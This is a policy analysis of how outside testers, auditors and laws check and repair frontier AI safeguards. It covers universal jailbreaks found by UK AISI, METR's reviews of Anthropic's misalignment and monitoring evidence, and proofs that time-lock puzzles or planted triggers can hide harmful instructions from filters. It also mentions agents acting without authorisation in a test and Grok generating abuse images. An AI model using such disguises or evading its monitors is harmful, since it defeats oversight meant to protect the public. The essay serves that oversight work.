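Developers often let government institutes test a model before release. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI a near-final version and another that refused fewer cybersecurity requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The less restricted version shows testers what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. UK AISI relies on Anthropic and OpenAI for access because its work with them is voluntary; it calls the arrangements "voluntary collaborations". The public usually sees only a summary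 of the results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* avoids comparing named models or developers, so customers can't tell from it which developer's safeguards lasted 10 minutes and which developer's lasted 7 hours.

Paid red-teaming companies mostly attack the finished product with its filters on, and the developer largely decides what counts as a success. In the biology tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied some of the questions and grading rules, and experts wrote others following OpenAI's classification of biological risks.

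Some outsiders review a company's risk report, its written case that the dangers of its models are acceptably low. They judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, usually without attacking the product. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done several of these reviews for Anthropic, with varying access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts with and without redactions, internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For a review in October 2026, it had only the company's internal report.

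Since that October, METR has also had people working inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like".

| Check | Access | Time | Criteria | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Near-final model, sometimes with fewer refusals | Days to weeks before release | The institute's own tests, plus harmful requests from the developer | The developer, with a public summary |
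| Paid red-teaming | Model with its safeguards on | 74 hours for one firm on Fable 5.1, over a month for four on GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly the developer's | The developer, with a public summary |
| Review of a risk report | The internal report, sometimes with documents and interviews | Published one to three months after the report | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | The public, after any redactions |
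| Embedded evaluation | Internal tools and systems | Continuous since October 2026 | The evaluator's own assessment of risk | The public, after any redactions |

None of these examiners can delay a release on their own authority. An internal OpenAI group decided that GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards were good enough. CAISI came closest to having a veto in June, when it and the NSA reportedly found Anthropic's first changes to Fable 5 inadequate and the model stayed offline. But their finding could keep the model offline only because the Commerce Department had already restricted it.

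From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. The other checks are voluntary. The audits won't be timed to launches, so the auditor will normally judge a product that is already on sale. The auditor's access will also matter a good deal, because someone who only reads the company's documents may never find the kind of bypass that UK AISI found by attacking GPT-5.5.

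Outside scrutiny is still fairly limited. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. A C+ means uneven testing and little external input. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

### The unverified fix to GPT-5.5

UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 showed why its cybersecurity safeguards mattered. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that had no active defenders. The attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. UK AISI judged that the model might be able to attack small, poorly protected company networks by itself once it had initial access.

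UK AISI also attacked OpenAI's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI then made several updates, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem.

OpenAI published the system card on 23 April 2026 with this check missing. If the company hadn't disclosed the gap, outsiders might have assumed that UK AISI had confirmed the repair. But OpenAI did not explain in the card what the configuration problem was, when anyone noticed it, or why it couldn't supply a corrected version before publication.

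The card also contains a more reassuring result. OpenAI's final safeguards blocked every confirmed high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak found by the outside red-teamers it had hired. Those jailbreaks came from separate campaigns, so the result doesn't cover UK AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI may well have blocked that one too, since it knew about the attack and had changed the safeguards in response. Still, UK AISI later found universal jailbreaks in every pre-launch round of testing of the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the April changes evidently didn't solve the general problem, even if they stopped the original technique.

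Checking the specific repair should have been quick, since retrying a known attack on a corrected copy would probably take much less time than the six hours needed to invent it. A search for close variants could take longer. But no rule required OpenAI to wait for the check before launch, or at least to arrange it soon afterward and publish the result.

The card also shows that a single launch can involve several configurations. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computing power for each answer. A day after publication, OpenAI updated the card to describe the safeguards for developers who use either model through the API. OpenAI also warns that scores for its older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. An auditor who reports on "GPT-5.5" therefore has to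 specify the version, service and date.

### What METR could read and what it could publish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and described the company's models as they stood on 15 July. METR published its review of the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, on 20 October, 67 days after the report came out and 97 days after the date it described. METR's review of the section on AI that automates research followed on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. Neither review tested Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, but a review of a report on those defences could easily take as long.

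Reviews can be faster. In March, METR (2026) published its assessment of a revised report on Claude Opus 4.6 nine days after receiving the revision, though it had already studied an earlier version.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

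METR based part of this judgement on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. That is a strong argument for giving outsiders unpublished material, but readers can't see the examples and have to trust METR's account of them.

METR calls the October review "relatively lightweight". METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it could have missed anything the company had overlooked or misunderstood. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method in response to the company's comments.

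For the November work, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators also saw extensive internal data. They agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If they had, the public first heard of the possibility almost four months later.

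A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

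METR could publish everything it wrote when it had little access, but much less of its evidence when it had a lot. The comparison is loose because the subjects differed and because research methods are unusually valuable to competitors. An audit of safeguards would face a similar problem, since its most informative evidence would often be a working bypass.

### Five configurations of Fable 5 in five months

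Anthropic has announced at least five configurations of Fable 5 and its successors since June.

| In use from | Configuration | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 at launch | First public version |
| 1 July | Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity filter | Blocks the technique that Amazon reported |
| August | Fable 5 with a new biology filter | Allows many more biology requests |
| September | Fable 5.1 | New model version, and filters that let users look for flaws in source code |
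| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | New model version |

An auditor who examined one of the five configurations would have missed the other four. The product changed four times in 153 days, or once every 38 days on average. At that rate, it would change nine or ten times a year, and a yearly audit of a single version would miss about that many configurations.

This is a minimum, because it includes only major changes that Anthropic announced and leaves out smaller ones, such as making hidden safeguards visible. Users also have different versions of the safeguards at any given time, depending on their verification tier.

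The count includes every change equally, but some matter much more than others. UK AISI attacked the launch version, CAISI tested the July filter, and three outside companies tested Fable 5.1, but Anthropic published no such tests of the August biology filter. Pre-release testing would not normally cover that change, because Anthropic made it between model releases.

Reporting delays make the problem worse. If changes arrive at random every 38 days on average, the chance that a product is still unchanged L days after an auditor examined it is

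e^(−L/38).

The chance that an audit still describes the current product is about 8% after 97 days, the time between Anthropic's July date and METR's October review. For an even chance, an auditor would have to report within about 26 days. If someone had examined Fable 5's safeguards on 15 July and published on 20 October, the findings would have been two configurations out of date.

Infrequent audits can still catch long-lasting failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, and that this changed its assessment of chemical and biological risks. An auditor who looks once a year at a random moment has an 11 in 12 chance of looking during a gap of that length, though they may still miss the fault. The technique that Amazon reported was usable for about 81 hours at most, so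 a yearly check would have less than a 1% chance of falling within that time.

### Proposals for faster assurance

Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay because they don't have to wait for a finished report. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving continuous access to a team like METR's. He wanted the evaluators to check whether the company follows its safety commitments and to report incidents. They would examine training processes as well as completed models. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others.

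An evaluator with continuous access could keep a secret collection of known bypasses and try them on the live product every day. If all 300 attacks in such a collection failed, the evaluator could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar attacks get through, provided the 300 were a random sample. Daily tests might have revealed an eleven-month gap almost at once if the collection had covered the right subject. They would be much worse at finding new kinds of attack, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed, so the evaluator would still need human testers, especially after a large change.

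Another option is to re-examine the product automatically whenever a change could affect the last result. METR made a similar commitment for a document in March, when it promised an updated review if Anthropic's public report changed enough to affect its opinion. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that its risk assessment would also apply to future models within stated limits. An auditor of safeguards could set similar limits and require a new test when a company exceeds them. Any change that lets more requests through should probably trigger a new test, which would have included the August biology filter.

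The workload depends on how thorough each re-examination is. If each of nine or ten changes a year required a 97-day review, two or three reviews would always be in progress. But if each change got 74 hours of testing, as Fable 5.1 did from Trajectory Labs, the total would be about 700 hours a year, less than half of one person's working time.

Auditors could also examine how a company repairs bypasses instead of judging any one version. They would choose past reports at random and check when each arrived, when the repair went live, whether staff tried close variants, and how many harmless requests the new filter blocked. If all 30 repairs in a random sample met the deadline, the auditor could be 95% confident that the company had made fewer than 10% of its repairs late. This result would remain useful after the next model release, as long as the same procedures stayed in place. It would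 not cover unreported bypasses, which would not appear in the repair records.

Published repair times would let outsiders make some of these checks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the independent body they propose could also give governments a basis for setting mandatory deadlines. Someone would need to check the figures, because a company could improve its average by starting the clock late, treating difficult cases as minor, or releasing quick patches that miss most variants. An auditor could detect all three by retesting a sample of repairs.

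### Cost, confidentiality and dependence

Testing powerful models takes more and more computation. UK AISI let GPT-5.5 use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on its simulated networks, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit, so a test with a lower limit might have underestimated the danger. The institute has released a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough and uses the computing time where results are more uncertain.

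Small teams can still find weaknesses. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, two people found more in OpenAI's systems, also in three weeks. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August, so a shortage of experienced testers may limit it more than a shortage of money. AI could do some of the reading. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's case on misalignment, though a company's own model is hardly an independent auditor.

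Companies also have good reasons for confidentiality. Anthropic says some safety information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Each outsider with access adds another way for it to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for public models in one and probed METR's public systems for weaknesses in the other. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Tests can also cause harm directly. UK AISI reported that AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test, and it has since strengthened the security of its testing systems. These incidents support strict rules for securing auditors' computers and handling working bypasses, but they don't justify keeping secret how long a repair took or whether an outsider confirmed it.

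The objection about dependence is harder to answer. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

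Anthropic's conditions for evaluators, which include holding no shares in the company they evaluate, cover financial ties but not friendships. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), METR's six-member team at Anthropic uses hardware and desks that the company provides. Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to the same report, which is an improvement on the terms of the October review, but it can still redact confidential information.

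METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the companies it reviews to criticize them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. The October and November reviews also included criticism that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid. But METR did not ask Anthropic to delay a product in any of these reviews, so they don't show what would happen if it did.

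Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges objects that METR can't check Anthropic the way a regulator can check a bank, and seems right on this point. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge doesn't give an evaluator the power to demand a document or stop a release.

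## How fast laws and regulators act

Governments can force a company to hand over documents or withdraw a product. The US government got Fable 5 taken offline within hours, but investigations and new laws usually take months or years. Several recent laws set short deadlines for AI developers to report serious harm, but not for repairing safeguards.

### What starts the clock

Three American states have passed similar laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) came first. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share much of its wording. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

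| Rule | Applies from | The clock starts when the developer | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | has good reason to believe that one has occurred | 72 hours |
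| EU code of practice | August 2025 | learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have set the shorter standard deadline of 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

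A jailbreak that has caused no harm doesn't count as a critical safety incident in any of these states. The New York and Illinois texts list four kinds of incident. One is death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, and another is death or injury after the developer loses control of the model. A third is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The last is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about, the only kind a user's jailbreak could plausibly cause. The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

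Even a disastrous jailbreak might not count as a catastrophic risk under these laws. Their definition covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". On a plain reading, that leaves out an attack in which a criminal used a jailbroken model to shut down a power grid and directed it throughout. The laws also exclude information that anyone could get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model.

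The EU code is broader but also depends on harm. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Merely demonstrating a jailbreak would not normally trigger any of these deadlines.

So no developer would have had to report the bypasses that Amazon, UK AISI and FAR.AI found in 2026. Both the 72-hour and the 15-day periods usually begin after the damage, which limits the benefit of the shorter one, but a quick report can still help the authorities warn other developers or possible victims. The public will learn little from these reports, because New York and Illinois exempt them from their freedom of information laws. New York will publish anonymised totals from January 2028, and Illinois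 from January 2029.

### The broader definition that New York dropped

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature originally passed it, could have covered serious jailbreaks. Its definition of a "safety incident" included the critical failure of a technical control and the unauthorised use of a model. Nobody had to be hurt, as long as the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident to the state.

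That text also required appropriate safeguards, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general seek a court order as well as a fine. Such an order could perhaps have required a company to repair a safeguard.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it entirely with California's. The compromise kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but replaced much of the text, including the definition of an incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that it also reduced the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

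Under the older definition, Anthropic and the administration would probably have disagreed about whether Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was evidence of increased risk. But whoever was right, a duty to report would have given the state a dated account of the bypass within three days, which the present law doesn't require.

### How existing laws could enforce a repair

None of the four rules sets a deadline for the repair itself, but the state laws can create one indirectly. They require each large developer to publish a framework that describes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois can fine a company that breaks its own framework. If a developer's framework said it would contain severe jailbreaks within 72 hours, those two states could fine it for taking longer.

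Companies have little reason to promise a response within a set time. Anthropic promises immediate measures against the most severe jailbreaks, but it doesn't specify a number of hours and decides for itself when the severity is confirmed. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The fines are small relative to developers' revenue. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of what any of them makes in a year. Later violations can be fined up to $3 million each.

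The yearly audit in Illinois may do more. An independent auditor must check whether the company complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, and must assess its internal controls. The company must show the auditor unredacted documents, can't make payment depend on the result, and must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit covers procedures and doesn't require anyone to attack the model, and a company could pass by following a framework that sets no deadlines for repairs.

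### The executive order of June 2026

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches.

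The order's clearinghouse deals with flaws in software that attackers might target, and the order doesn't mention jailbreaks. The independent body that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would deal with flaws in the AI model's safeguards. The two are connected because a bypass that helps people break into computers does less damage if the computers' owners have already installed the patches. CNAS similarly suggests that when a jailbreak gives many more people the ability to attack, the government can help protect the likely targets as well as press for a fix to the model. Anthropic has said it will take part in the clearinghouse.

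The order also gave departments 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities. If the director of the NSA decides that a model is powerful enough to be a "covered frontier model", its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Thirty days would be a large improvement on the five that some evaluators now get, but it is a maximum, and developers don't have to agree. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

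The June order's section on frontier models states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department demanded a licence for Fable 5, using export-control powers that the order didn't affect. Even a close reading of the order would not have warned a company how the government would respond to a jailbreak. Anthropic has since called for rules that are "codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all developers.

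### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs, including children. They could do this with a short request and no jailbreak. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Grok produced and X spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Internal documents suggested that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

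Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and demanded an explanation by 9 January, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*. X replied on time. On 9 January, it also limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, but people could still make the images for free in the separate Grok app. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Reuters reporters tested Grok over the following weeks and still got sexualised images in most attempts, even after telling it that the person in the photograph had not consented.

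The restrictions came within days, but each left an obvious gap. The subscription rule reduced the number of people who could make the images, but Grok would still make them for subscribers. The later block came closer to fixing the problem, but Reuters's results suggest that X either tested it poorly or applied it to only some versions of the product.

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, a week after first contacting the company. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) sets out what the regulator must establish, including whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and took proportionate measures to protect users from it. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

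On 3 February, Ofcom said that its investigation of X could not include xAI, the company that makes Grok, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reported. Britain's Online Safety Act gives Ofcom limited power over images that a standalone chatbot creates, so the regulator had to concentrate on how those images spread on X. It could therefore do little about the separate app that had undermined X's first restriction.

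Later that month, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok in February and March using their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October, nine months into the case, Ofcom dropped the parts about protecting children from pornography to concentrate on illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional decision.

The investigation did produce one quick fix. Ofcom noticed that some accounts could see pornography on X without passing an age check, and X made changes as soon as Ofcom told it. The flaw appeared only in specific circumstances and had nothing to do with the original reports about Grok, so it was probably easy to fix. But the case shows that a regulator can get a problem fixed long before it reaches a decision, if its staff find a specific fault and the company doesn't contest it.

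The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not finished the case by early December, more than ten months later.

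### Orders, investigations and legislation

| Action | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order on Fable 5 | Order, 12 June 2026 | Model offline the same day | Under 5 hours |
| Ofcom's first questions to X | 5 January 2026 | Reply by 9 January | At most 4 days |
| Ofcom's investigation of X | 12 January 2026 | No provisional decision by 14 October | Over 9 months so far |
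| EU investigation of Meta | April 2024 | Preliminary findings on scam advertisements, 3 December 2026 | Over 2.5 years so far |
| EU ban on AI tools that undress people | Reports about Grok, late 2025 | Ban in effect, early December 2026 | About a year |
| New York's RAISE Act | First Senate text, 27 March 2025 | In force, 1 January 2027 | 21 months |

An emergency order works best when a delay of days could be disastrous and the government can't yet tell how bad the problem is. It needs little evidence, so it is fast but easy to get wrong, and a total shutdown affects every honest user. CNAS recommends that the government match its response to the assessed severity. Officials could ask for a patch, require broader changes to the safeguards, limit access to people with verified identities or, for the most serious risks, cut off public access. They need to test the jailbreak before they can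 choose sensibly among these options.

Investigations are slow partly because the law protects the company under investigation. Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and give X a full opportunity to respond before it makes a final decision. In the Meta case, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced its findings more than two and a half years after the Commission opened proceedings, and Meta can still contest them.

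An investigation at that speed can't close a particular bypass. But it can establish why a company's safeguards failed, using internal documents that outside testers never see, and punish a company that neglected them for years. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which gives even a rich company a reason to hire more safety staff. The threat works only if it is credible. Vergnolle warns that if the EU can't secure meaningful consequences over child abuse images, which are clearly illegal, it will struggle with more contested harms such as disinformation.

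Legislation is usually the slowest of the three, but not always. The EU's ban on "nudification" tools took effect before the Commission had finished investigating Grok under the older law. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only better enforcement of the ones it had. The ban gives regulators something simpler to prove, because they can test whether a tool undresses people instead of judging whether a company's risk assessment was adequate, but it will still depend on the same kind of enforcement. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

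New York's 21 months are more typical. Anthropic changed Fable 5 about once every 38 days, and a product changed at that rate would go through about 17 versions in 21 months. A legislature therefore can't usefully specify which filter a company should run, but it can decide who has to be told about a failure, what records companies keep, who may inspect them and how large the fines are. Those rules don't need to change with every model.

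### Whether the law should set repair deadlines

Developers currently decide how quickly to fix a jailbreak, and outsiders can rarely find out how long a fix took. A binding deadline would limit how long developers could take and require a recorded starting date, which would produce the time-to-fix figures that no developer now publishes. It would matter most for providers like xAI. When FAR.AI reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, it received only an automated reply. Anthropic and OpenAI already have staff responding at all hours.

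A deadline would also be easier to enforce than a general duty. Ofcom has spent most of a year examining whether X took "proportionate" measures. With a fixed deadline, a regulator would need to show when the company received a report and that the reported technique still worked after the deadline, which a tester could check in an afternoon.

There are precedents for requiring quick fixes, though they cover easier tasks. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, can order civilian federal agencies to install software patches by a set date, but by then the patch usually exists. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take illegal content down "swiftly" once they know about it. That is easier than stopping jailbreaks, because a platform can confirm that it has deleted an image, while a developer that blocks one jailbreak prompt can't be sure the next one will fail.

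That uncertainty is the main argument against deadlines. A company under time pressure could block only the exact prompt in the report and declare the jailbreak fixed, leaving close variants open, or it could make the filter so strict that it blocks the variants and a lot of legitimate work. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day and can release either a rough filter now or a refined one two weeks later. If the rough filter blocks an extra 0.1% of harmless requests, releasing it early means blocking 140,000 of them over the two weeks. That is reasonable if it stops help with a biological weapon, but hard to justify if the bypass reaches only into the safety margin. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's June filter for Fable 5 involved the same kind of tradeoff.

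Companies can also come to treat deadlines as targets. Year after year, software makers typically use most of the 120 days that the Zero Day Initiative gives them to fix a flaw. Some of those flaws were surely hard to fix, but the consistency suggests that many companies work to the deadline. A 30-day limit for jailbreaks might slow down a provider that now fixes them in a week. If the limit applied only to severe jailbreaks, developers would have another reason to grade reports as minor.

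These objections are strong against a single deadline for complete repairs, but much weaker against a short deadline for containing the few most serious bypasses, with more time for a lasting repair. To contain a bypass, a company could use a rough filter, restrict the affected feature to verified users or withdraw it temporarily. The lasting repair would have to pass tests on close variants of the bypass, and the company would publish how many more harmless requests the repair blocked. Someone other than the developer would grade each bypass's severity. For minor bypasses, publishing repair times would probably be enough.

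The Fable 5 case shows why such a rule would be difficult to apply. Anthropic's first version of the repair might have come close to meeting a 72-hour limit, but government testers reportedly wanted more, and nobody had told the company in advance what an adequate repair would have to achieve. If a law set a 72-hour limit without defining an adequate repair, the company and the government would have to argue about the definition during those 72 hours.

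## What patching cannot fix

A legal deadline can make a company repair a bypass sooner, but some weaknesses would remain even if every company complied. A safety filter always makes some mistakes, however often its developer retrains it, and a developer cannot patch a copy of a model that someone else has downloaded.

### Mistakes at the edge of a filter

If someone changes a blocked request one word at a time until the filter allows it, then at some step the filter must block one version and allow the next, which differs by a single word. It is right about both only if that change turns a harmful request into a harmless one. A perfect filter would have to change its verdict at the right word in every such sequence, but the training examples include only a few requests from a few sequences.

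Retraining a filter on a request it missed moves the boundary between allowed and blocked requests in that area, but the new boundary passes between other pairs of similar requests, and the filter will misclassify some of them. People also disagree about borderline requests, so the training labels are least reliable where the filter's accuracy most depends on them.

A filter's mistakes near its blocking threshold do little damage if the requests there really are borderline, and a provider can lower the threshold to create a safety margin. Disguised requests are more dangerous. A filter responds to features that usually accompany harm, such as certain words or subjects, and an attacker can look for a very harmful request that lacks them. Such a request may score so low that even a wider margin wouldn't catch it.

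### Proofs that some disguises defeat every fast filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no fast filter can catch every disguised harmful prompt. In the paper's setup, the model is untrusted and a filter reads each prompt before the model does. The filter's trainers can try prompts on the model but can't look inside it. The filter must run much faster than the model, since otherwise a developer might as well use the filter in the model's place. It must also let through nearly all prompts from some varied source of innocent ones.

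Given a suitable source of innocent prompts, Ball and colleagues construct a model and a second source of prompts that make this model produce harmful answers. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish these prompts from the innocent ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message quickly so that opening it takes a long time. In the standard version, the sender multiplies two large prime numbers to get N and hides the message behind

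x^(2^T) mod N,

which means squaring x T times and keeping only the remainder after division by N. The sender knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to do the T squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. In the proof, the harmful instruction is inside such a puzzle, and the puzzle is hidden in text that looks like any other innocent prompt. The model runs for long enough to open it, but the filter doesn't.

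If s is the share of harmful prompts that a filter blocks and f the share of innocent ones, being unable to tell them apart means that

s ≈ f.

A filter that stopped 95% of these disguised prompts would also block about 95% of innocent ones. Retraining can't improve on this, because the limit applies to every filter of that speed.

The result establishes only that such models exist. The model in the proof looks for hidden puzzles and opens them, and Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but they reply that theoretical weaknesses have often foreshadowed real attacks. In 2016, for example, someone stole over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. The warning is fair, but the proof gives no estimate of how often a disguise would work on a commercial model or how much it would cost to find.

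Developers can also avoid some of the assumptions. A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle, although running it might take as much compute as running the model again. Anthropic's probe and one of OpenAI's filters read the model's internal activations, so the theorem, which covers outside filters, doesn't apply to them. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't make it safe. This supports building safeguards into models, which both companies have started to do.

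Some of the other proofs assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. Under that assumption, even filters with far more computing time than the model fail. A commercial model might cooperate in this way if someone had tampered with it during training. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model misbehave when it received particular prompts. A planted trigger is much simpler than a cryptographic key, but it would serve a similar purpose.

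Filters on answers face a related limit. Ball and colleagues show that, assuming harm is hard to judge, a malicious model can give harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from a safe model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain customers. They say a filter is easy to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise. Instructions for a weapon are probably closer to this easy case, because an attacker needs an answer clear enough to follow, and an expert could usually recognise such an answer as harmful.

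A filter could also rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. Ball and colleagues' result about such filters depends on watermarks, which are hidden patterns that identify text as a particular model's work. If a watermark survives a certain kind of editing, a hidden instruction can survive a filter that edits prompts in the same way. Progress on watermarks that are hard to remove would therefore be evidence that this type of filter can fail.

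### Imperfect defences that are still expensive to defeat

An imperfect filter can be useful, since most attackers care less about whether a bypass exists than about how much effort it takes to find. Safes are similar. Any safe can be opened, so testers rate them by how many minutes they resist tools. UK AISI's experts got past every system they tested, but the difference between a bypass that takes 10 minutes to find and one that takes seven hours matters a good deal to someone with less skill.

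Filters also work better when a provider combines them with account bans. Let q be the chance that an attempt gets past the filter and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the account banned. An attacker needs 1/q attempts on average and loses about

d ÷ q

accounts along the way. If one attempt in 1,000 works and 5% of failures lead to a ban, that is about 50 accounts. The filter still has holes, but an attacker who must pass an identity check for each account may give up before finding one. This protection is weakest against an organisation that can buy accounts in bulk.

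### Harmless parts of a harmful project

Some attackers don't need a bypass because they can split a project into questions that honest people also ask, then combine the ordinary answers themselves. This is usually called decomposition. A filter that reads one request at a time can't stop it without blocking everyone else who asks the same question. If attackers and honest users send identical text, s equals f exactly, which can be proved without cryptography.

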